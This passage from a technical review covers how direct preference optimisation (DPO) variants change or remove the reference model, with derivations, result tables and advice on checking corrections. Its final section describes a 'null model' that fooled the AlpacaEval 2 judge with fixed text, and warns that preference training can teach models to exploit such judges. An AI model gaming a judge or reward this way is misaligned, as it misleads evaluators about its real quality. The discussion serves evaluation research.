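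DRPO estimates that probability in two steps. An auxiliary preference model ĝ first predicts how often the policy's answers would beat those in the dataset. The human labels then correct the prediction. For a pair with answers y₁ and y₂, where Z is 1 if the annotator chose y₁ and 0 otherwise, the correction is

½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] (Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)), with w(y) = π(y | x)/π̂ref(y | x).

The weights w let the dataset's answers represent answers sampled from the policy. If ĝ is accurate, Z − ĝ averages to zero, so errors in the weights add no bias. If π̂ref is the model that generated the answers, the weights are right and the correction removes the error in ĝ. When both are wrong, the remaining bias is of the order of the product of the two errors, so two errors of 10 per cent would contribute roughly 1 per cent.

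Xu and colleagues also derive upper bounds on how far each method can fall short of the best expected reward under Bradley-Terry. The reference error appears on its own in DPO's bound, but only multiplied by the reward error in DRPO's. A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. DPO's bound can be loose, because with unlimited labels an unrestricted policy concentrates on the best answer as β shrinks, whatever the reference.

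The bounds also assume that the ratio w stays below some constant, which is hard to ensure for long answers. If the policy raises each token's probability by 5 per cent, w is about 17,000 for a 200-token answer. DRPO clips large ratios to limit noise and keep training stable, but this weakens the correction on answers where the policy has moved furthest, so the method relies more on ĝ there.

On TL;DR, with the same kind of mismatched reference, DRPO beat seven variants of DPO, with win rates from 57.5 to 98.5 per cent. It did less well on HH, where the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model only matched DPO and a version with a more general preference model did better. On AlpacaEval 2, the general version won 86.4 per cent of length-controlled comparisons with the starting model, about 6 percentage points less than Dr. DPO. The quality of ĝ evidently still matters a good deal.

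### How the source of answers moves the optimum

Chen and colleagues prove that unless preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly, DPO's optimum depends on the distribution the answers are sampled from, even for a policy with unlimited capacity. Their proof uses the fact that, at the optimum, each answer's chance of beating an answer drawn from that distribution, as implied by the policy, must equal its true chance. A different distribution weights the opposing answers differently, which can change the optimum.

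Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C, each with 60 per cent of the votes. These preferences contain no cycle, but they don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which would require A to beat C 69 per cent of the time. With a uniform reference, β = 0.1 and equal sampling of the three pairs, DPO makes A about 15 times as likely as B. If C becomes very rare in the data, the ratio rises towards 58, although the votes between A and B haven't changed.

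IPO depends on the source of the sampled answers even under Bradley-Terry, because its optimum uses each answer's average win rate against answers from that source. For example, if two good answers have rewards 2 and 1 and a bad one has reward −3, both good answers nearly always beat the bad one, so comparisons with it hardly distinguish them. If the bad answer makes up 90 per cent of the samples and the good ones share the rest equally, IPO at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the best over the second-best by 1.4. If the bad answer makes up 20 per cent, the factor is 6.5. DPO's factor is e^10 in both cases.

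Chen and colleagues prove more generally for IPO that, under suitable conditions, sampling more from the better answers widens the gaps between them and makes the policy less varied. A developer who replaces an old model's answers with a stronger model's may therefore get a more concentrated policy without changing β.

Choosing the sampling distribution separately for each prompt can also help. If one answer wins a majority against every other answer, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first, although finding that distribution requires some knowledge of the preferences. But for some preferences that put the answers in a clear order, no distribution covering every answer makes IPO reproduce the whole order.

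The corresponding result for DPO is weaker because it covers only small changes in sampling and a weighted sum of the gaps, and it neglects a term that is small only when the gaps are already large. The claim that the sum strictly falls as sampling becomes more even also fails for Bradley-Terry preferences, under which the optimum doesn't move.

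## Replacing, mixing, updating or removing the reference model

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and change only the reference model. If a fixed model π′ replaces πref and gives every answer nonzero probability, DPO's derivation still holds and the optimal margin becomes Δ′ + Δr/β, where Δ′ is the margin of π′.

The KL penalty now measures distance from the new reference π′, so it no longer limits how far the policy moves from its starting model. The pairs also start with unequal gradient weights. If the starting policy's margin is Δ₀, a pair's initial weight is σ(β(Δ′ − Δ₀)), which is largest when the new reference favours the preferred answer much more strongly than the starting policy does.

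### How much depends on β

The strength of the penalty matters at least as much as the choice of reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, using each starting model as its own reference. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and ranking accuracy is the policy's own accuracy on validation pairs.

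| β | Mistral-7B, score | Mistral-7B, ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B, score | Tulu-2-7B, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5% | 8.5 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3% | 10.0 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used to train Zephyr and Tulu 2, two well-known DPO models. The next smaller value tested made the answers worse, even though ranking accuracy kept rising.

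Liu and colleagues traced part of the damage to a few tokens, whose probabilities DPO changed enormously at a low β. The probability of the token that ends an answer fell the most, so answers became longer. The KL penalty applies to the answer as a whole, so it doesn't prevent an extreme change in a single token's probability.

### A stronger model as the reference

Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference with a more capable model, either Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scored 20.6 on its own, or Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 34.4. The table gives the trained policy's score at the best β for each combination.

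| Starting model | Itself as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only when it is compatible with the policy. Mistral-7B and Mistral v0.2 come from the same base model, whereas Tulu-2-7B descends from Llama 2. The pattern is plausible but rests mostly on one result. Mistral's gain of 4 points is probably not noise on a benchmark of about 800 prompts, but Tulu's gain of 0.7 points could easily be. They leave open how to measure compatibility in advance.

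The best β in both successful pairings was 1, at least 50 times larger than before. At β = 1, a 73 per cent preference adds only 1 to the optimal margin, so the optimal policy is almost the same as the new reference. The trained Mistral policy also scored about the same as its reference. The training therefore looks more like distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, than learning from preferences. A developer with access to the stronger model should compare the result with that of training a model to imitate the stronger model's answers directly.

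Llama 3 and Tulu 2 split text into tokens differently, but this didn't prevent training, because DPO uses only the reference's total log-probability for each answer.

### Pre-DPO: a trained policy as a guide

Developers without a stronger model can train one. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, first run DPO or SimPO as usual. They then discard the trained policy as a policy but keep it as the reference, return to the original starting model, and run DPO again on the same data. The gradient weight in this second run is

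σ(β(Δguide − Δθ)),

where Δguide is the trained model's margin. Suppose β = 0.1 and the first run raised one pair's margin by 20 and lowered another's by 20. Their initial weights are 0.88 and 0.12 instead of 0.5 each, so the second run concentrates on pairs that the first run managed to learn. Clipping does roughly the opposite, since it gives extra weight to pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. (The full version of HyPO combines the two, with a clipped SimPO-trained reference.)

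When both runs use DPO, with β₁ in the first and β₂ in the second, the population optimum is

Δref + Δr(1/β₁ + 1/β₂).

A single DPO run with a smaller β has the same optimum as the two successive runs. For Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on chat data, the best values were β₁ = 0.005 and β₂ = 0.2, equivalent to a single β of 0.0049. In three of the four models tested, the combined value was within 17 per cent of β₁. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the second run would therefore have changed little, so any benefit must come from the effects of limited data and imperfect optimisation.

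There was a benefit on AlpacaEval 2 in all eight comparisons, shown here as length-controlled win rates.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO with DPO guide | SimPO | Pre-DPO with SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on chat data | 10.5% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3% | 39.3% | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on chat data | 24.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
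| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2% | 53.3% | 51.7% | 54.6% |

Extra training doesn't explain the gains. Ordinary DPO for two epochs, which takes the same amount of compute, scored 11.0 and 35.2 per cent on the two Llama models, below Pre-DPO's 12.5 and 39.3.

Pan and colleagues also report higher average gradient weights at the end of training, which they take as a sign of better data use. This is weak evidence, because a guide with larger margins raises the weights automatically.

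A guide may also have memorised wrong labels, and it then gives them high weight. To test the effect of the guide's training data, the researchers split UltraFeedback in half. On one half, a guide trained on the same pairs improved DPO by 2.3 points, and a guide trained on the other half improved it by 1.3. On the second half, neither guide changed the score by more than 0.2 points. The benefit varies with the data, and nobody has tested it with deliberately flipped labels.

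### Several references at once

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, proposed penalising the policy's average distance from K reference models:

E[r(x, y)] − β Σ αₖ KL(πθ ‖ πₖ),

where the weights αₖ add up to 1. They considered the exact solution too difficult and maximised a lower bound on the objective instead. This gives the DPO loss with a combined reference, the weighted harmonic mean

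π̃(y | x) = 1 / Σ (αₖ/πₖ(y | x)).

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models (2025)* proves that the exact solution is simpler. The right reference is the normalised geometric mean, in which each model's probability is raised to the power αₖ before multiplying. The average KL divergence is the expected value of log πθ − Σ αₖ log πₖ, and the sum acts like the log-probability of a single reference. The normalising factor cancels in the margin, so the exact DPO reference margin is the weighted average Σ αₖΔₖ. With fixed weights this is ordinary DPO, so all of its theory applies.

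The two means can differ a lot on long answers. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred and rejected answers log-probabilities of −160 and −150, and a second model gives them −260 and −230. The reference margins are −10 and −30, and with equal weights the exact combination is −20. The model that gives an answer the lower probability dominates the harmonic mean. Here that is the second model for both answers, so the harmonic mean's margin is −30. Raising the first model's weight to 0.9 leaves it at −30, because the weight changes both answers' combined probabilities by the same factor.

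Le and colleagues noticed that models from different families can differ by hundreds of units of log-probability, which made training unstable. They therefore clip every additional model's log-probability to within a fraction ε of the starting model's. They divide a total allowance, usually 0.1, between the two answers in a pair, with the larger part going to the less probable answer. In the example, this moves the second model's log-probabilities to about −168.4 and −157.1, and the combined margin becomes −11.3. Clipping therefore stabilises training by removing most of the second model's influence.

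Their weights αₖ also vary by pair, each in proportion to the size of that model's margin on the pair. This weighting and the clipping both depend on both answers in a pair, so the same answer can have different reference probabilities in different pairs. The loss stays swap consistent but can lose cycle consistency, in which case no single reference distribution describes it.

With a Llama 2 policy and Mistral as the second reference, this method predicted held-out preferences 3 to 5 points more accurately than DPO on three large datasets. However, accuracy was calculated using the reference model, which differed between the methods. The results on six general ability tests are more convincing. With three references, the method's average score was about 1 point higher than DPO's for each of three starting models. On the hardest of the small datasets, the method's accuracy was 61 per cent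 with clipping and 45 per cent without it, compared with 54 per cent for DPO.

A later test was less favourable. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with seven references of up to 14 billion parameters, using length-normalised losses. The original weighting failed numerically within five batches on UltraFeedback, even with a lower learning rate. They designed four better ways to set the weights, but on SafeRLHF, a safety preference dataset, ordinary DPO still beat every multi-reference method when it used any one of six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, only one multi-reference method beat single-reference DPO, and the error bars were wide.

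That method averaged separate DPO losses, one per reference, and this usually did better than the harmonic mean in these experiments. But averaging losses has a different optimum from averaging margins. If two references have margins of 50 and −50, β = 0.1 and 73.1 per cent of annotators prefer A, the exact solution gives a margin of 10. The averaged loss gives 48, close to the more favourable reference's margin of 50.

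Wu and Echarghaoui suggest that the reference should serve only as a check on coherent language, and that nearly all the learning should come from the preference pairs. Their results fit this view, although they used one small policy and 5,000 training pairs per run. Both experimental papers used the harmonic mean, so the exact geometric version still needs to be tested.

### A reference that follows the policy

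Another 2024 line of work updates the reference during training. In TR-DPO, from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, there are two ways to do this:

- **Soft update.** After every training step, the reference's parameters become α times the policy's parameters plus 1 − α times the reference's previous parameters.
- **Hard update.** Every τ steps, the reference becomes a copy of the policy.

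The aim of updating the reference model is to reduce over-optimisation, the decline in quality that often occurs as a policy moves away from its reference. The DPO loss flattens as relative margins grow. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that once training has started to lower the probability of both answers in the data, this flatness makes the trend hard to reverse. Updating the reference brings the relative margins back towards zero and restores the curvature of the loss.

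Updating the reference during training also removes the limit on distance from the starting model. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most R/β, where R is the range of the rewards. One epoch on UltraFeedback takes about 480 steps at a batch size of 128, so copying the policy every 32 steps creates 15 successive references. Even if training never went past the optimum for each reference, the bound on the distance from the starting model would be 15R/β.

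With soft updates at α = 0.6, one of the recommended values, the reference trails the policy by less than one step on average. Relative margins stay near zero and every pair keeps a gradient weight of about 0.5, so the loss is close to that of the unweighted method that produced repeated words in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. This loss has no finite optimum, and how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The soft-update runs didn't collapse, presumably because they were short enough.

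The evidence on over-optimisation comes mainly from Pythia 2.8B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues. The researchers varied β and compared the policy's KL divergence from the starting model with GPT-4's ratings of its answers to 150 provocative prompts. TR-DPO and DPO did equally well when the divergence was small. As it grew, DPO's ratings fell earlier, while TR-DPO's reached a higher peak. Lowering β in ordinary DPO therefore didn't reproduce the benefit. This is good evidence that divergence alone doesn't determine quality, though it comes from a small model and a narrow set of prompts.

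TR-DPO won 8 of 12 direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, which covered dialogue and summarisation, three sizes of Pythia and both kinds of update. All four losses were for the two larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on chat data had a length-controlled win rate of 27 to 28 per cent with TR-DPO, compared with 18.2 per cent for DPO, but the DPO score came from an earlier paper. Yuan and colleagues reached 24.3 per cent with DPO on the same kind of model and data, which would reduce the gain to about 3 points. The gain for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was also about 3 points.

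### Errors passed from one round to the next

Iterative DPO repeats the whole procedure. In each round, the policy writes new answers, a judge labels them, and the previous round's policy becomes the next reference. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, argue that this passes errors along. If eₜ is the error in the log-odds that round t learns from its labels, the margin after n rounds is

Δref + (nΔr + e₁ + … + eₙ)/β.

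Random errors partly cancel, but an error that recurs grows as fast as the correct signal.

One remedy merges the policies from all rounds so far into a single reference by averaging their parameters. A short training run learns the weights of this average from preference pairs while the policies stay frozen, and an entropy bonus discourages it from putting all the weight on one policy. Each round still continues training the previous round's policy.

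They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge, and randomly flipped some of the labels. A small GPT model then compared each policy's answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model.

| Labels flipped | Win rate after round 1 | Round 3, previous policy as reference | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
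| 10% | 56.8% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With 10 per cent of labels flipped, ordinary iterative DPO peaked at 61.5 per cent in round 2 and then declined, while DPO with the merged reference kept improving. With 70 per cent flipped, most labels were wrong and both methods got worse, though merging slowed the decline.

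The gain was 7 points even with no flipped labels, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation. A merged reference also stays closer to the starting model, so it acts as a stronger penalty. If merging averaged the margins exactly, a fixed share for the starting model would keep the total shift bounded, as with partial updates, but the learned weights don't guarantee a fixed share. Fu and Xue include a simple average as a control, which reached 63.7 per cent with 10 per cent of labels flipped. They don't include the more obvious control of keeping the starting model as the reference in every round.

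### Removing the reference

Setting Δref to zero on every pair gives the loss −log σ(βΔθ). This is DPO with a uniform reference, which gives every possible answer the same probability. Liu and colleagues prove that it corresponds to maximising the reward r plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r/β), so the DPO derivation still holds, but the reference contains no knowledge of language.

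In an experiment, Mistral-7B trained with this loss scored 12.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and averaged 745 tokens per answer, compared with 16.3 and 359 tokens for DPO. The uniform reference may be part of the reason, because a uniform distribution over all texts up to some maximum length puts nearly all of its probability on the longest texts, which vastly outnumber the shorter ones.

SimPO, introduced in 2024 by Meng and co-authors, removes the reference more successfully by changing the score as well. It uses the average log-probability per token and requires a fixed margin γ:

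−log σ(β log πθ(y⁺ | x)/|y⁺| − β log πθ(y⁻ | x)/|y⁻| − γ).

In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the best β was always 2.5 and the best γ was between 1.0 and 1.4. These values aren't comparable with DPO's β because the scores are averages per token. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, a pair's gradient weight falls below one half when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by more than 0.48.

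*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reasonably interprets SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference, but it also interprets γ as that reference's margin, which isn't reasonable. A uniform distribution over answers has a margin of zero on every pair. A uniform distribution over tokens has a margin that depends on the answers' lengths, but this also becomes zero once each answer's log-probability is divided by its length. For the margin to be a positive constant, the reference would have to depend on which answer the annotator chose. So γ is a separate addition, and it fails the swap test like any other constant required margin.

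Without γ, SimPO does have an optimum under Bradley-Terry. It satisfies

π(y | x) = exp(|y|(r(x, y)/β − c(x))),

where c(x) makes the probabilities add to 1. If every answer had the same reward, all texts of the same length would be equally probable, whether they were fluent or random strings of tokens. A real run stays fluent because it starts from a fluent model and stops early. In DPO, the reference also helps to preserve fluency. This is the stability that SimPO gives up, and Pan and colleagues cite the original SimPO paper for a higher risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier.

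SimPO can still produce better models. In the Pre-DPO experiments, it clearly beat DPO on the two models fine-tuned on chat data but scored slightly lower on the two instruction-tuned models. Pan and colleagues suggest that length normalisation helped the instruction-tuned models less because their training pairs were the models' own answers and differed less in length.

These comparisons depend heavily on tuning. ORPO, another method without a reference model, appeared to beat DPO, scoring 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 against 13.4 for the DPO-trained Zephyr. Liu and colleagues reversed that result just by lowering DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.01.

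### AlphaDPO: an adaptive reference

AlphaDPO starts from SimPO and brings the reference model back to vary the required margin between pairs. Its implicit reference is

π̂(y | x) ∝ U(y | x) (πθ(y | x)/πref(y | x))^α,

where U is uniform. Training treats π̂ as a constant when it computes the gradient, although its value changes with the policy. A pair's required margin is γ plus α times β(Δθ − Δref), after standardising the latter to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the dataset. The policy's own score is the per-token average from SimPO.

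Wu and colleagues describe this as an interpolation that gives SimPO at α = 0 and matches DPO at α = 1. The SimPO end is correct, but the DPO end isn't. Leaving out the standardisation and length normalisation, the quantity inside the sigmoid is

β((1 − α)Δθ + αΔref) − γ.

At α = 1 the policy's margin drops out, so a pair's gradient weight stays constant during training. The reference margin also has the opposite sign from its sign in DPO. AlphaDPO therefore gives pessimistic pairs more weight, as clipping does, whereas in DPO their weight falls during training. AlphaDPO lies between SimPO and DPO only in that it combines SimPO's score with DPO's reference model.

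The sign also affects where training leads. With γ = 0 and the same simplifications, the expected gradient on a pair vanishes at

Δθ = (Δr/β − αΔref)/(1 − α).

For β = 0.1, α = 0.1 and Δr = 1, AlphaDPO's optimum is 16.3 when Δref = −47 and 5.9 when Δref = 47. The corresponding DPO optima are −37 and 57. AlphaDPO thus pushes the policy away from the reference model's preferences, and DPO's guarantee of a bounded distance no longer applies. Wu and colleagues connect the adaptive margin to a KL penalty, but only by using the value for a single answer to approximate an average over possible tokens.

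AlphaDPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.0 to 3.1 points above SimPO's across three models, one of which, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was tested with two versions of the training data. Its KL divergence was no higher. In ablations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the newer data, SimPO scored 55.6 per cent. Adding either πref to the power α or its inverse gave 56.3 per cent, so the direction of the correction made no difference there. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the inverse, which favours pessimistic pairs, did better by more than 3 points. Letting gradients flow through the implicit reference reduced the Llama score from 58.7 to 2.7 per cent, so an implementation has to block them.

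### Memory, computation and tuning

Developers can compute a fixed reference's margins before training, so even a 70-billion-parameter reference need not take up memory during the run. This doesn't work for TR-DPO, because its reference keeps changing. Training then requires a second copy of the model in memory, which takes about 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision, and an extra pass through that copy at every step.

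| Option | Extra cost compared with DPO | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger fixed reference | One pass of the larger model over the data | β, over a much wider range |
| Pre-DPO | A complete earlier training run | Settings for both runs |
| Several references | One pass per reference | β, model weights, clipping range |
| TR-DPO | Reference stays in memory, with a pass at every step | β, and α or τ |
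| Merged reference (TPMM-DPO) | Saved policies and a short run to learn their weights, on top of iterative DPO | β, entropy bonus |
| SimPO | None, and no reference pass | β, γ |
| AlphaDPO | None beyond the usual reference pass | β, γ, α |

Tuning a method can take more compute than running it. Pan and colleagues tried seven values of β for DPO and up to twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then searched over learning rates for the two best settings of each. Pre-DPO needs one such search for the guide and another for the final policy. When Pre-DPO was compared with two epochs of DPO, the final training runs used the same amount of compute, but finding good settings took more for Pre-DPO.

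## Checking that a correction works

Papers on corrected losses usually go straight from a derivation to a benchmark score. A good score can come from a better learning rate, longer answers or a lucky run rather than the correction, and a bad score doesn't show what went wrong. Most faults are easier to find before running the benchmark, with checks in roughly this order.

| Check | Error it catches |
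|---|---|
| Tests on paper, such as swap and cycle consistency | A loss whose optimum nobody can state |
| Simulation with three answers | Wrong signs, and an optimum that moves with the comparison counts |
| Reference margins logged with answer lengths | A length bonus that looks like a correction |
| A run that changes only the reference term | A gain from a better starting point or an added margin |
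| Equal tuning for every method | A weak baseline |
| Several training seeds | A lucky run |
| KL divergence on the policy's own answers | A gain that comes only from moving further |
| A known share of flipped labels | A correction that overrides a reference model that was right |
| Tests of general abilities | Lost knowledge or reasoning |

### A simulation with three answers

With only three possible answers, a computer finds the exact optimum of a loss almost instantly, and we can compare it with the policy the loss is meant to produce. This set-up is enough:

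1. Give answers A, B and C the rewards 2, 1 and 0, and reference probabilities proportional to e⁻⁴, e⁻² and 1 (0.016, 0.117 and 0.867). The reference model then ranks them in the wrong order, with a margin of −2 for A over B and for B over C.
2. Compute the KL-optimal policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and normalising.
3. Compute the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which are 0.731 for A over B and B over C, and 0.881 for A over C. To simulate label noise, replace each probability p with (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where ε is the share of flipped labels.
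4. Give the policy one logit per answer and fix C's at zero. For each pair, average the corrected loss over the two possible labels, using p and 1 − p as weights, and multiply by the number of comparisons n. Minimise the sum over the three pairs.
5. Compare the fitted margins with the exact ones, and repeat for other values of β, ε and n.

Mistakes are easiest to make in step 4. For the label that prefers B to A, the code has to recompute the reference margin with B as the preferred answer. That margin is +2, so clipping doesn't change it. Code that clips the margin only once per pair would simulate a loss with no reference model.

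DPO is the first control. Without label noise, its fitted margins should match the exact margins to several decimal places, whatever the counts. The second control is a known tilt. For example, a penalty of 0.5 on answer A should lower its margin over B by 0.5/β.

The table gives the margin of A over B without label noise. The last three columns differ in how often annotators compare A with C, relative to each of the other two pairs.

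| β | Exact optimum and DPO | Clipping, A–C a tenth as often | Clipping, equal counts | Clipping, A–C ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.59 | 1.73 | 1.85 |
| 0.1 | 8.00 | 9.51 | 9.64 | 9.77 |

At β = 1, the KL-optimal policy still gives the worse answer a higher probability, and clipping reverses this, as intended. The clipped optimum varies with the counts by only about a quarter of a unit, which is a minor fault in this example. The simulation should also cover realistic reference margins, for example by repeating the last row with a margin of −47.

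Flipping 20 per cent of the labels, with β = 0.1 and equal counts, reduces DPO's margin from 8.0 to 3.2 and clipping's from 9.6 to 4.6. DPO's optimal margin now depends on the counts too, ranging from 3.6 when A–C comparisons are rare to 3.0 when they are common. This is because random flips move strong preferences towards 50 per cent by more than weak ones, so the probabilities no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model. When labels are noisy, a corrected loss should therefore be compared with DPO on the same labels, as well as with the KL-optimal policy.

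The last variation replaces the exact probabilities with N sampled labels per pair and repeats the sampling and refitting about a thousand times. The loss has a finite minimum only if a chain of wins leads from every answer to every other. With one label per pair, 87 per cent of draws fail this condition, and with ten labels 2.4 per cent do. It's better to report the share of failures, or to add the same small penalty on large logits to every method, than to drop those draws silently. Even with 100 labels per pair, the standard error of DPO's margin at β = 0.1 is about 1.9 when the true margin is 8.

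Testing a correction on three free logits can't show how a neural network generalises or whether its optimiser gets near the optimum. But it's easy to add limited capacity to the test by making the policy depend on a single parameter, as in the example from Gopalan and colleagues.

### Training runs that isolate the correction

Before training, it helps to record each pair's reference margin, both in total and per token, and the token counts of both answers. If a correction acts mainly on pairs with a longer preferred answer, it may be working as a length bonus. One way to check is to measure its effect on pessimistic pairs whose answers have similar lengths.

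The first training comparison should change only the reference term and keep the starting weights, data order, β and learning rate the same. Yuan and colleagues tested HyPO's clip this way, separately from the full system with its extra components. A second comparison should tune each method separately, because identical settings aren't equally good for both losses. For example, a correction that raises the gradient weights may need a lower learning rate.

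*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tuning matters, using only ordinary DPO on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the 4-billion model, the best and worst combinations of β and learning rate were about 295 Elo points apart, which means that the best would win 84.5 per cent of direct comparisons with the worst. The best settings raised the model only 176 points above its starting point, and the worst left it below that point. A paper could therefore report a large gain over DPO just by choosing a poor setting for DPO.

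Validation loss is a bad way to choose settings. Mahadik and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best setting for each model had a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. Picking the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model this meant picking the worst setting. Yuan and colleagues used validation loss to choose among two learning rates and two values of β for each method they reproduced. Their DPO baseline may therefore be weaker than it could have been, although the same problem applies to HyPO.

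Settings don't transfer reliably between models or datasets. The best setting for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst one in the shared grid for the 4-billion-parameter model. Moving the best settings from one preference dataset to UltraFeedback caused no regret at 0.6 billion parameters but the maximum regret of 1 at 8 and 14 billion. Short runs on the model being trained were more useful. After about 30 per cent of training, the ranking of the settings had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, which is high enough to drop the worst candidates early.

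Every method should also be tuned over the same number of settings. Suppose a developer tries 24 equally good settings, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The best score will be about 2.9 points too high on average. With four settings it will be about 1.5 points too high, so a new method tuned over 24 settings gets an unearned advantage of 1.4 points over a baseline tuned over four. Scores on the same prompts are correlated, which reduces this effect, and choosing settings on separate prompts removes it.

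### Seeds, distance, flipped labels and other abilities

Three training seeds are a common minimum, but they give wide intervals. If s is the standard deviation between seeds, the 95 per cent interval for the mean is ±2.5s with three seeds and ±1.2s with five. Ferrara and colleagues used three, and compared each run with the DPO run that had the same seed to calculate how much bias it removed. One of their baselines, EM-DPO, models annotators as a mixture of a few types. It removed 9 per cent of DPO's shift towards women's names, plus or minus 24 percentage points, so a single run could have made the method look useful or harmful.

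A trained policy's KL divergence from the starting model measures how far it has moved, even if the correction uses another reference. Estimating this divergence requires answers sampled from the trained policy rather than the answers in the dataset, which that policy didn't generate.

It helps to report the divergence both per token and per answer. In the small model that Ferrara and colleagues trained on MultiPref, SamPO's divergence per token was a third higher than DPO's (0.044 compared with 0.033). SamPO's answers were longer, so its divergence per answer was nearly 50% higher.

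The label-flipping test should flip 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the training labels at random, use the same flipped pairs for every method, and leave the test labels unchanged. Wrong labels are usually more common among pessimistic pairs, so a correction for those pairs will give the flipped labels extra weight, and the test measures how much harm that does. Fu and Xue's experiment with merged references is a good example to follow.

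General abilities need separate scores, because an average can hide a loss. Mahadik and colleagues used seven fixed tests, including science questions, school mathematics and common sense, and found that results on one test were a poor guide to which DPO settings were best on another. The average correlation between two tests ranged from −0.10 to 0.27, depending on model size, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 between chat benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate on the fixed tests was five times the best one for chat.

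Small differences on such tests may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues also tested CPO on IFEval, a set of about 540 prompts with instructions, where a program can check whether the model followed them. The model trained with CPO followed them in 35.1 per cent of cases by the strict measure, the DPO model in 34.0 and the starting model in 32.4. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so CPO's 1.1-point lead over DPO isn't evidence of an improvement.

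### What AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure

Most of the evidence for corrected losses comes from two chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge compares the tested model's answer with a stored answer from a November 2023 version of GPT-4, which is normally also the judge. The raw win rate is the judge's average preference for the tested model. Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts, selected from questions people asked on a public site for comparing chatbots. The judge is usually the same, but the opposing answers come from an older GPT-4, and the judge sees each pair in both orders.

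Dubois and co-authors introduced the length-controlled win rate in 2024. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the instruction's difficulty. They then recalculate the win rate with the length difference set to zero. When they asked the same GPT-4 model to be concise or verbose, its raw win rate varied from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent, while its length-controlled rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent.

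The length adjustment can change a conclusion. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, full HyPO's lead over SimPO fell from 7.9 points on the raw win rate to 0.5 after length control. Neither number is the true difference in quality, because some longer answers are better and the regression doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding. It also doesn't adjust for other features, such as formatting or a confident tone, except where they vary with length.

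### Judge bias and gaming

Researchers have found that language models used as judges can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, and that they tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. The second bias affects AlpacaEval 2, where the judge normally wrote the opposing answers. It lowers every policy's score, but probably by less for a policy that has learned to write like GPT-4.

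GPT-4 also supplied the original ratings in UltraFeedback, the training set for many of these experiments. A correction that fits those ratings more closely may therefore learn GPT-4's biases as well as its criteria for quality, and AlpacaEval 2 will reward both. This is a particular problem for methods meant to remove annotator bias, because removing a bias that the annotator shares with the judge may lower the model's score.

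In 2024, Zheng and co-authors deliberately cheated the AlpacaEval 2 judge with a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the question. They designed the text to confuse the judge, and the model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent, so a high win rate doesn't require useful answers. Nobody suspects the papers discussed here of cheating like this, but preference training can teach a model milder ways to exploit the same weakness without anyone intending it.

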